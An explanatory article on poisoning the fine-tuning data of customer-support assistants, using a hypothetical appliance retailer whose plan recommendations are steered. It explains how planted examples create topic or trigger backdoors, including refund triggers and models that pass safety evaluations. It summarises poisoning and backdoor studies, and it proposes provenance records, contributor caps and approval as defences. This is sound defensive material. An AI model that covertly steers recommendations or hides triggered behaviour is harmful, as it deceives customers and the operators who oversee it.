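# Poisoned fine-tuning data in customer-facing assistants: how a few manipulated examples steer recommendations and offers, and how to find and remove them

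## What it means to poison a fine-tuned assistant

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning model's training examples to change how the model behaves. It concerns any company that trains a chat assistant on its own support conversations. The assistant learns tone and product knowledge from those conversations, and it can just as easily learn a bias towards one product or a habit of making offers that nobody at the company approved. A poisoned assistant may still be polite and get the returns policy right, and favour one product only when a customer asks what to buy.

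### How a company makes a support assistant

Most companies start from a base model instead of training a language model from nothing. Another firm has already trained this model on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and usually also to follow instructions. The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a few thousand example conversations. Each example pairs a customer's message with the response the assistant should give.

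At each position in a recorded response, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the token which really does come next in the recording becomes likelier. Formally, it looks for weights θ that make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

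Here x_i is the conversation up to the response in example i, y_{i,t} is the t-th token of the recorded response, and y_{i,<t} is the tokens before it. Suppose a response begins by recommending a protection plan and then names one. The base model may have spread its probability over several plan names. Training on this example raises the probability of the recorded name and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the combined probability of the alternatives. The formula has no term for who wrote an example or why, so a response that a careful agent typed counts the same as one that a dishonest contractor planted.

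Some companies add a round of training on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked better and the other worse. This training moves the model towards the responses marked better, so someone who tampers with the marks can steer the model at this stage too.

Once the assistant is in service, its weights normally stay fixed, and the company's software builds an input around each customer message. The software puts a system prompt in front, which is a standing instruction about the assistant's role and manner. Often it also searches price lists, manuals and policy pages for relevant passages and adds them to the input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The reply depends on both the weights and the full input, but training produces only the weights.

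A hypothetical retailer sells household appliances and protection plans that cover repairs. It fine-tunes its assistant on 10,000 support conversations. In 300 of them, the customer asks which protection plan to buy. Somebody with access to the data wanted to sell more of one particular plan, so they manipulated 200 of these conversations to make the response steer the customer to it. The other 9,700 conversations, about late parcels and leaking dishwashers, were not manipulated.

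If the retailer's own sales department had ordered the steering, the same 200 conversations would reflect company policy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), includes intent in its definition of poisoning, in which the attacker crafts samples to manipulate the model. A poisoned example is a training example that someone wrote or altered to make the trained model behave as they want. The text of the example may not show that intent, so whoever inspects the retailer's data has to know what the retailer approved.

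### Everywhere, on a topic, or on a hidden trigger

Poisoning can change an assistant's behaviour on all inputs. If someone mixes enough wrong or garbled answers into the retailer's data, the assistant will misstate delivery times and muddle order numbers for all customers. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls this availability poisoning, and notes that it usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics because the loss of quality is large. A subtler version would keep the quality intact but add a recommendation for an outside repair firm to every reply.

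The retailer's 200 conversations change only what the assistant recommends when a customer asks about protection plans. This is topic-targeted poisoning, in which an ordinary subject that customers raise in good faith triggers the planted behaviour.

The switch can also be something that no honest customer would type. An attacker might plant examples in which an odd phrase in the customer's message leads the assistant to offer a full refund long after the returns period has ended. The attacker and his friends can then claim the offer whenever they like, without other customers ever seeing it.

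Whatever switches the behaviour on, be it a word, a topic or a circumstance, is the trigger, and planted behaviour that appears only in the presence of its trigger is a backdoor. Usage varies here. Some researchers keep "backdoor" for hidden phrases and file topics under "targeted poisoning". Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, concede in a footnote that their own topic-based attack strictly belongs under targeted poisoning, and call it a backdoor anyway because a defined scenario sets it off. They also give the behaviour an exact form. Let T be the set of questions that fit the trigger and p an instruction in plain language, for instance to favour a certain plan. The poisoned model M then behaves like this:

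$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ followed by } p, & \text{if } x \in T \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The instruction p never appears in the input or anywhere in the training data. The data contain only questions and the responses that p would have produced, and the model learns the pattern that connects them.

Planted behaviour is hard to find for different reasons depending on whether a topic or a hidden phrase triggers it. Every tester who asks about protection plans will see the steered recommendation, but most will probably not suspect it, because the assistant is supposed to recommend plans. A tester is very unlikely to type by chance the hidden phrase that triggers an unearned refund, though anyone who saw the refund would immediately recognise it as wrong.

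### Measuring the poison and its effect

The poisoning rate is the fraction of all training examples that are poisoned. For the retailer, that is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The local share is the fraction of training examples on the same topic or with the same trigger that are poisoned. For the retailer, that is 200 out of 300, or two thirds.

Someone who reads 50 conversations from the file at random should expect to find one poisoned example, while someone who reads 50 of the conversations about protection plans should expect to find 33. The second proportion, the local share, is also the better first estimate of what the model has learned about plans. A model that copied the proportions in its examples would push the favoured plan on about two in three customers who asked about plans, and thousands of conversations about parcels would do little to lower that rate. Real models do not copy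 proportions so exactly. If the attacker uses a hidden phrase that occurs in no honest conversation, every conversation containing it is poisoned, so the local share is 100% however few examples the attacker plants.

Two further quantities describe the trained model. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs meant to trigger the planted behaviour that actually do so. If the retailer asks its assistant 100 new questions about protection plans and the assistant steers the customer to the favoured plan in 70 of them, the rate is 70%. That figure needs a comparison, because an unpoisoned assistant would also recommend the plan to customers it suits. When Yan and colleagues measured negative answers about abortion, for example, the model already gave them to 10% of test questions before any poisoning. The useful number is the rise over the base model's rate or, better, over the rate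 of a model fine-tuned on the same data without the suspect examples.

The other quantity is how normally the model behaves elsewhere. Yan and colleagues measure this with two sets of questions. General questions on many subjects show whether overall quality has dropped. Contrast questions resemble the trigger questions in form but differ in topic, so they show how far the planted behaviour spreads. For the retailer, contrast questions might be about which washing machine or delivery option to choose. The attacker's ideal result is an assistant that steers customers on plans, answers the contrast questions even-handedly and scores well on everything else. A single quality score averaged over all support questions could easily miss this steering.

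### The same biased answer without poisoning

When a customer asks about protection plans, an assistant may recommend one suspiciously strongly for several reasons, most of which don't involve changes to the model's weights. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST points out, so text meant only as information can act as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types such text, perhaps to get a discount. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides it in a web page or document that the assistant will read. A retrieved document can also do harm without containing any instructions. For example, someone could edit the retailer's comparison page to make one plan look best, and the assistant would repeat what the page says. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations can also pick up a planted note.

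| What someone alters | Where the change sits | Who meets it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conversations (poisoning) | The model's weights | Every customer whose question contains the trigger | Retraining or repairing the model |
| The user's own message (direct prompt injection) | The input of one conversation | The user who typed it | A new conversation |
| A document the assistant retrieves | The document store or an outside website | Customers whose questions call up that document | Correcting or deleting the document |
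| The assistant's stored memory | Usually one user's saved notes | That user, in later conversations | Deleting the note |

Some companies already try to market themselves by tampering with the memory of AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies, in web links that passed through email. The links typically sit behind a button that offers an AI summary of a page. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a ready-made request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", although it involves no training. The 50 prompts were attempts, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time. Every case traced back to a real business and none to criminals, which shows that there is a commercial motive for biasing an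 assistant's recommendations. The finding is not evidence that anyone has acted on that motive by tampering with fine-tuning data.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks from a non-profit foundation, also counts manipulated embedding data as poisoning. Embeddings are numerical vectors that represent text, and software uses them to search documents by meaning, among other things. Under this wider definition, some tampering with a retrieval system is data poisoning. The narrower sense, in which poisoning works through training and ends up in the weights, is more useful to an operator because it separates problems that need different repairs. An operator can restore a doctored comparison page or retrain a poisoned model, but neither repair fixes the other problem.

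A rough way to tell them apart is to ask the fine-tuned model and the base model the same questions about the plan, giving both a neutral system prompt, no retrieved documents and an empty memory. If only the fine-tuned model favours the plan, the cause lies in the fine-tuning, though the bias may come from honest conversations that happened to favour the plan. If the fine-tuned model's bias disappears, the documents, the memory or the usual system prompt are more likely causes. This second result is weaker evidence, because poisoned training can produce a bias that appears only in certain circumstances, and the test may have removed them.

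### From worm signatures to instruction-tuned models

Poisoning is older than chat assistants. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, while Zhao and colleagues credit the idea to Barreno and colleagues. Other early research showed that training a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail could make it block legitimate messages. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users poisoned it, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In 2017 Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor with BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the trained classifier put any image with the patch into the class they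 had chosen. By 2023 the target had become instruction-tuned language models, which developers fine-tune on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, often with examples that outsiders contributed.

NIST regards poisoning as difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. The real incidents it describes all involved systems that kept training on whatever the public sent in. A support assistant that its owner retrains every few months on recent chats is fairly similar to those systems.

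Wan, Wallace and colleagues reported the early result on instruction-tuned models in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They assumed an attacker who can slip 50 to 500 examples into a much larger pool of training data but cannot see the model's weights. They fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half for judging sentiment and half for detecting toxic text. They added examples that mentioned "James Bond" and carried a positive label to five of the datasets. They then tested the model on negative texts that mentioned James Bond, taken from thirteen tasks not used in training. With 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the training data, the model labeled 92.8% of those texts positive, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

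Those 100 examples carried false labels, which a careful reviewer could have caught. Wan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with clean-label examples, in which the text was positive and correctly labeled. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. This attack is weaker but more worrying for a support operation, because its examples are harder to catch in review. In a chat assistant, a clean-label example is one whose response is fluent and answers the question. All 200 of the retailer's steered conversations could meet that standard, since each recommends a real plan to a customer it might suit. The manipulation would show only in how often the same plan is recommended.

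In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues trained a model on a collection of 756 tasks. They chose between 2 and 72 of the tasks at random and added poisoned examples to them, to break the model on any request that contained the trigger phrase. Its outputs on such requests shrank to an average of two characters. On requests without the phrase, it scored 47.4, compared with 46.2 for an unpoisoned model.

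These results come from models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters, which are small and dated by 2026 standards. Most of the headline figures concern a choice between two labels, which is easier to plant than a recommendation in prose. The results show that a small number of examples can be enough, but they are a poor guide to the rate an operator should expect from a current model. Even within the paper, larger models were more vulnerable in one experiment and less vulnerable in another. In the sentiment experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the planted errors as the 770-million-parameter one. In the experiment that degraded performance on every task, the largest model lost the least, 25.0 points compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

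## Where manipulated examples can enter the training data

A support dataset usually mixes several sources, and different people can alter each one. Someone vouching for the retailer's 10,000 conversations can start by listing each source, who could have changed it, and which record would show the change.

| Source | Who could alter it | How much they could reach | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
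| Logged customer chats | Agents, customers, anyone who can edit the stored file | Their own chats; for an editor, the whole file | The original log in the chat system |
| Contractors' work | An annotator, a supervisor at the contracting firm, a thief with a login | One person's batches, or everything the firm delivers | Annotator, batch and edit history for each example |
| Public datasets | The publisher, outside contributors, a new owner of a web address | Whatever the retailer copies | The publisher's fingerprint of the file and the date of the copy |
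| Responses written by another model | Whoever controls that model or its instructions | Every response it writes | Model version and prompt for each response |
| Customers' ratings | Anyone with a customer account | As many ratings as their accounts can give | Account, time and the full conversation behind each rating |
| A base model that someone else fine-tuned | Whoever trained or stored it | None of the examples, but all the weights | The name and fingerprint of the original model |

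Agents that gather their own training data by using tools add a further route, through the websites and systems they visit.

### Logged chats and contractors' work

Customers write about half of every chat, but their messages have little direct influence because fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict only the responses. A customer could praise one protection plan in a hundred chats with little effect on what the assistant recommends, unless the praise also appears in the replies. A human agent might repeat it out of politeness. An earlier version of the assistant might repeat it on request, and that reply can enter the training data if the retailer retrains on the assistant's own chats.

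NIST describes a similar weakness in software that detects attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can cause the detector to miss the real attack later.

Agents have more control than customers because they type the responses. An agent who earns commission on one plan could steer 200 conversations towards it. This would not count as poisoning, because the agent did not mean to change the model, but the model would learn the same preference. Someone who can edit the stored file has the widest reach. They can rewrite any agent's replies, or raise the favoured plan's share by deleting conversations that recommended other plans. Comparing the file with the original chat log would reveal both kinds of change.

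Companies also hire contractors to write example answers, correct logged ones or mark the better of two responses. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate such contractors, though they note that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of planting text on the public web.

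There is better evidence of what a dishonest annotator could achieve once inside. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes experiments that used manipulated preference data to train a reward model, which scores responses. A language model then learned from the highest-scoring responses and came to mention a chosen entity favourably, while the reward model's ordinary evaluation scores showed little sign of tampering. Negative opinions were generally harder to plant. If that still holds for current models, a contractor would find it easier to make the assistant praise one plan than criticise a competing one.

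### Public datasets and generated responses

A retailer short of examples might add a public collection of customer-service dialogues. The publisher can alter such a collection, and sometimes an outsider can too. Some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher posts the hash, and the retailer recomputes it after downloading. A match means that the file has not changed since the publisher made the hash, but it doesn't rule out examples that were poisoned before then.

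Poisoned examples in a public dataset can also affect tasks other than the one they were written for. The positively labeled James Bond examples that Wan and colleagues planted also led the model to classify toxic and obscene texts as harmless if they mentioned James Bond. A retailer that searched only the sales conversations in a public dataset could therefore miss planted praise for a brand in other parts of the data. However, poisoning a public dataset is an unreliable way to attack one particular retailer, because the attacker has to guess which dataset that retailer will use.

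A company can also have another language model write or polish its example responses. Changing one line in that model's system prompt then affects every response, so the prompt needs as much protection as the dataset.

Reading the responses may not be enough to show that they are safe. Banerjee, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although its training data never mentioned them. The researchers call this subliminal learning, and it occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. A retailer meets that condition if last year's assistant writes the training examples for this year's and the base model hasn't changed. A preference for owls is very different from steering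 customers to a protection plan, but using a different base model to write the examples is an easy precaution.

### Customers' ratings

Manipulated examples can enter through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though customers can only rate what the assistant has already written. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack under this restriction. The attacker sends messages that lead the model to produce a false statement in some replies and a normal answer in others, then rates the false statements up and the normal answers down. The company later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

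KTO and DPO, the two training methods in the experiments, both track how far training has moved the probability of a response:

$$r = \log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}$$

Here p_new is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response after a given message, and p_old is the probability it gave before this round of training. KTO uses single ratings, raising r for responses with a thumbs-up and lowering it for those with a thumbs-down. DPO uses pairs of responses and increases the r of the better response relative to that of the worse one.

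In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with KTO on 2,000 rated responses, 200 of them from the attacker. They tried to make it present invented things (such as an animal) as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skips a security check. On questions with two options, the model chose the false claim about an invented thing up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For the false news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

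Customers ask open questions, though, and the attack mostly failed on those. With up to 5,000 responses and up to 40% poison, the model fell back on its prior knowledge about both the invented things and the news. Even when the attacker supplied half of a set of 10,000 in a preliminary run, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of solutions with just 200 poisoned responses. DPO gave much weaker results than KTO, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, which overstates DPO's effect.

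They suggest that strengthening something the model already does is easier than overriding what it knows. If so, the code result is the most relevant one for the retailer, because its assistant already recommends several plans and an attacker would only need to make it favour one. This is an inference from a single coding flaw in a small model, and the researchers did not test product recommendations.

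This attack leaves a fairly distinctive trace, because the customer's message already contains the words that later get a thumbs-up in the assistant's response. A company that stores only the response and its rating discards that evidence.

### Base models that someone else has fine-tuned

A retailer may start from a model that another firm has already fine-tuned for customer service. Anything that firm or an intruder planted in the model comes with it, and some backdoors survive further training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

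An attacker who can change a model's weights may not need to poison its training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons to make an agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

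The comparison requires the original weights, so the retailer has to know which model its supplier started from. It is also designed to detect edited weights. If the supplier planted a preference through ordinary fine-tuning, the weights would probably shift as broadly as in an unmanipulated model, and the comparison would miss it. Microsoft also suggests using AI agents as auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this.

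### Provenance records, caps and approval

Provenance is the record of where each example came from and who has changed it since. The retailer should record a source and an author for every example as it enters the collection. Depending on the type of example, this means the chat and the agent, the contractor and the batch, the public dataset and its hash, or the generating model and its prompt. If someone edits an example, the retailer should keep the earlier text and add the editor's name to the record. It should not train on examples that have no recorded author.

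When the collection is complete, the retailer freezes the file and computes its hash. Someone who did not assemble the data signs the hash with a private key. The training software recomputes the hash and stops if it differs. The retailer keeps the key on a separate machine, because an intruder in the training system could otherwise alter the file and sign the new hash. Storing the signed hash with the finished model lets the retailer confirm later exactly which conversations the model was trained on.

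A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. The 200 steered conversations would pass if they were in the file before then, so the retailer also needs to cap the share of each topic's examples that any one contributor can supply. Suppose one contractor wrote all 200, and twenty other people wrote five each of the remaining 100 conversations about plans. A cap of 2% of the whole dataset would allow 200 examples per person, so it would not exclude any of the contractor's conversations.

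Even then it is easy to miscalculate. Five percent of 300 plan conversations is 15, so the retailer might keep 15 of the contractor's examples and remove 185. Only 115 plan conversations would then remain, and the contractor's share of those would be 13%. To hold the share at c when the other contributors supply h examples, the retailer can keep at most k of the contractor's:

$$k = \frac{c\,h}{1-c} = \frac{0.05 \times 100}{0.95} \approx 5.3$$

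Keeping five examples cuts the local share from two thirds to 5 in 105, just under 5%. The other twenty contributors have five examples each, so they also stay within the cap.

If m contributors collude, a cap of c on each one limits their combined local share only to m times c. With c at 5%, four could reach 20% and fourteen could restore the original two thirds. A contracting firm therefore needs its own cap, looser than the cap on each annotator, and the retailer should treat linked customer accounts as one contributor.

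Percentage caps also become too permissive as a dataset grows. A cap of five percent on 6,000 plan conversations would allow 300 from one person. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage for attacks with a hidden trigger, so a fixed maximum per person is a sensible addition. It is also the only cap that works against a hidden phrase, because the retailer cannot apply a topic limit to a phrase it does not know about.

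Under the cap, this retailer loses 195 of its 300 plan conversations and would have to replace them. A small company where three people answer every question about plans could not apply a 5% cap and would have to rely more on approval.

Every example that mentions a price, a refund or a named product goes for approval to someone who wrote none of them and has the current price list and refund rules. A steered recommendation may look legitimate on its own, so the approver should see all the conversations about plans together, with a count of how often each contributor recommended each plan. The count would make it easy to notice if one person had recommended the same plan 200 times.

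### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports most of this procedure, though in much less detail. In its taxonomy, NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests access controls, data sanitization and validation, and mechanisms that attest to a dataset's provenance and integrity. It also warns that poisoned data may be very difficult to detect in a large training corpus, which is a good reason to control what enters the corpus.

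OWASP recommends tracking the origins and transformations of data in a machine-readable inventory, vetting data vendors rigorously and using version control to detect manipulation. It also advises storing information from users in a searchable database instead of training on it, so that the operator can correct it without retraining. A retailer following this advice would not train its assistant on customers' claims and corrections. OWASP's ten measures do not include a cap on contributors.

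The main recent standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. It lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Its thirteen principles include "Identify, track and protect the assets", "Secure the supply chain" and "Document data, models and prompts".

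The trade site AI News reports that under the standard, a firm that fine-tunes an open model counts as both a developer and a system operator, and must document where its training data came from. By that reading, the retailer could not leave this documentation to the supplier of its base model. In January 2026, WiredGov reported that the UK would update its AI security code to match the standard.

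NIST's more detailed rules were still unfinished in August 2026. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including their training and test data. A NIST outline (2026) covers the fine-tuning of predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, so it does not directly address chat assistants. According to the National Law Review, NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile extends supply-chain checks to the provenance and integrity of data.

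### How realistic the threat is

Banerjee argues that poisoning the later stages of training takes insider access, because most of that data is private. By contrast, anyone can put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. An insider may succeed more often, because they can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee is writing about leading AI companies, and insider access is probably easier to get at a retailer. Contractors and seasonal agents already have it, and if the retailer trains on ratings, its customers in effect have it too.

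Outsiders can also steal an insider's access. On 17 November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's official agent-framework package carried code that stole credentials. Developers install the package to build AI agents, and it has about 190,000 downloads a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) lists login files for Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, among the targets. The article does not report that anyone used the stolen credentials to tamper with training data.

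The closest thing to a real case that Banerjee describes was apparently an accident. xAI's Grok 4 model had trained on posts from X full of one researcher's jailbreak prompts, which are messages designed to get round a model's safety rules. Afterwards, a short prompt containing the researcher's pseudonym was enough to make the model ignore those rules. The case shows that a production model can pick up a working backdoor from public text written by outsiders.

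NIST, OWASP and Banerjee describe no confirmed case of poisoned fine-tuning data in a deployed customer assistant. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique either. The 31 companies that tried to plant notes in assistants' memories needed only a web link, and a firm that wants favourable recommendations has little reason to bribe a contractor while it can use links instead.

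The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Banerjee notes that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicize it, and a steered recommendation may never look like an attack. A retailer that found 200 conversations promoting the same plan but had no record of who wrote them could not tell whether they came from a dishonest contractor or an overeager sales team.

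## How poisoned examples change what an assistant recommends

If the retailer misses the 200 steered conversations and fine-tunes its assistant on them, nobody can calculate in advance how strongly the assistant will promote the favoured plan. But several groups of researchers have deliberately planted similar preferences in models and measured the results. Some counted how often a model named a brand, while others rated its tone towards a subject or checked which brand it recommended. These outcomes need separate treatment, because a model can name a brand in many answers without recommending it in any of them.

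### Naming a brand

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, tested whether poisoned fine-tuning data could make a model mention a brand in its answers, a kind of poisoning called content injection. They started from 52,000 general examples, each a question with a response. In 1% to 10% of them (520 to 5,200), they replaced the response with one that GPT-3.5-turbo had written to include the name McDonald's, a procedure they called AutoPoison. The questions were unchanged and covered many subjects, so the planted behaviour had no trigger and the brand could appear in answers on any subject.

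Shu and colleagues then fine-tuned OPT, an early family of open models from Meta, in three sizes from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and asked each model 15,011 questions written by people. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the brand name at least once. The success rate rose with the poisoning rate, and the larger models named the brand more often than the smaller ones. The results are plotted without exact figures, so they show the trend but can't be compared precisely with another study's. For comparison, they also inserted the brand name at a random point in existing responses. These clumsy examples, which a reviewer would probably catch, had less effect than the fluent ones.

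The poisoned models still wrote well. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, and a lower value usually means more fluent text. For the largest OPT model, it rose slightly, from 2.55 without poison to 2.78 with 10% poison. The evidence that poisoning left general ability intact is weak. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% on a broad exam of four-option questions before poisoning and 25.36% after. Guessing would score 25%, so the model showed almost no knowledge that poisoning could have damaged.

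The brand count is a loose measure of success, as the sample answers show. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, a poisoned model listed McDonald's first. It explained a type of programming interface and added that McDonald's uses it. When asked for an unpopular opinion, it said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. All three answers count as successes, although none would send a customer to a restaurant and the last criticizes the brand.

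Shu and colleagues also tested an uncommon restaurant name, a fictional shop and a video link as targets in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The fictional shop had the largest effect of all. The model also reproduced the link exactly and introduced it as a recipe or a helpful video, depending on the question. The name of a retailer's protection plan is probably rare or absent in the base model's original training text, so it may be closer to the fictional shop than to McDonald's.

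The same procedure can also make a model unhelpful. In a second attack, the poisoned responses declined ordinary requests and gave a plausible reason. A model trained on them told someone with a broken air conditioner that it could not help because it had no access to the appliance. A support assistant that refused requests this way could lose many customers to a competitor.

### Brand mentions through preference data

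Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, measured the same outcome for companies that train on preference data. They poisoned 3% of a public collection of about 160,800 response pairs, or roughly 4,800 pairs. In each poisoned pair, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the better response to name a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration) and added a short everyday sentence to the user's message as the trigger. They trained 22 open models on the poisoned collection with DPO, which learns from such pairs, and tested them on 8,552 messages.

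The attack success figure is the percentage-point rise in the share of answers that name the target, compared with the same model trained on clean pairs. This comparison excludes mentions that would have occurred anyway, which were few. The clean models named Tesla in at most 10 of the 8,552 answers.

The effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four targets, mentions of the target rose by 82 points in Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Even after five passes over the poisoned data, the Yi model's mentions of Tesla and Trump rose by less than 10 points. Results also varied within a single model. At the same dose, the share of Qwen-2.5-7b's answers that named Starbucks rose by 78 points, while the share that named Tesla rose by only 4. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama-3-8b, the rise in Tesla mentions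 ranged from 5 to 97 points. A model that resists one test attack may therefore be vulnerable to another that differs only in the brand or the trigger.

They also tested the poisoning in supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary training on example responses that the retailer uses. The table shows the percentage-point rise in mentions for the three models they tested in both settings.

| Model | Tesla, through preference data | Tesla, through supervised fine-tuning | Starbucks, through preference data | Starbucks, through supervised fine-tuning |
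|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.3 | 67.7 | 3.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3-8b | 5.6 | 94.8 | 14.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 98.4 |

Poisoning worked on all three models in supervised fine-tuning, though two of them look fairly safe in the preference columns. A company that trains in both ways but can check only one dataset thoroughly should start with the example conversations used for supervised fine-tuning.

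Hillel and colleagues got much weaker results with DPO when their attacker could only rate the model's own answers. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wrote the preferred response. An annotator who can edit responses is therefore a more serious threat than a customer who can only rate them thumbs up or down.

Without the trigger, most poisoned models named the target in a share of answers less than 2 percentage points higher than the clean versions did. Llama-2-13b was an exception and mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of its answers to ordinary messages. With the trigger, answer quality could drop noticeably. On 100 messages, GPT-4o-mini compared answers from clean and Starbucks-poisoned versions of Qwen-1.5-14b with the better responses in the original data. It judged the clean model's answer more helpful 58% of the time and the poisoned model's answer more helpful 34% of the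 time.

Fu and colleagues varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla it is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where f is the share of answers that name Tesla and r is the poisoning rate, both as fractions. With no poison the formula gives 0.06%. At a rate of 1% it gives 0.25%, and at 3% it gives 4.5%, fairly near the 5.7% they measured. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the share by about four.

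They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially alter a model, but their formula does not support this. It predicts that a small dose has almost no effect, with only one answer in 400 naming Tesla when 1% of the pairs are poisoned. The fit is also unreliable where the attack works best. For Qwen-1.5-14b, it predicts Tesla in 6.5% of answers at a 3% dose, when the measured figure was 65%, and in 140% of answers at a 5% dose. The formula is therefore unsuitable for estimating how much poisoned data is tolerable.

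### Changing the tone on one topic

A mention can be neutral or hostile, so a recommendation also depends on tone. The best evidence on tone is still a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues. They took the 52,000 general examples used to fine-tune Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's first Llama model, and replaced 520 of them (1%) with questions about a single topic and subtly slanted responses. They then asked the fine-tuned model 200 new questions about the topic and had ChatGPT classify each answer as positive, neutral or negative.

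They also ran a version with the same number of poisoned examples and the same hidden instruction, but they attached the instruction to questions drawn at random from the general collection, as in AutoPoison.

| Topic and planted tone | Before poisoning | 520 examples on the topic | 520 examples on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | 10.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | 34.5% |
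| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | 22% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | 88% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | 92% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | 50.5% |

The poisoning rate is 1% in both of the last two columns, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Only seven of the 52,000 original examples mentioned Biden, and a random draw of 520 would most likely contain none of them. The model in the last column was therefore trained on hardly any examples of answering a question about Biden, whereas the other model was trained on hundreds. For the retailer, 200 steered conversations about plans are therefore more dangerous than 200 conversations about parcels that plug the plan.

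The plugs would still matter. On the topic of OpenAI, the random version raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 34.5%, higher than the targeted version reached on abortion. An operator who has cleaned every conversation about plans therefore cannot assume that the assistant's answers about plans are unaffected.

The slant in the poisoned responses, rather than extra training on the topics, made the model's answers more negative. When Yan and colleagues added the same questions with ordinary responses, negative answers stayed at 0.5% for Biden, 4% for OpenAI and 8.5% for abortion.

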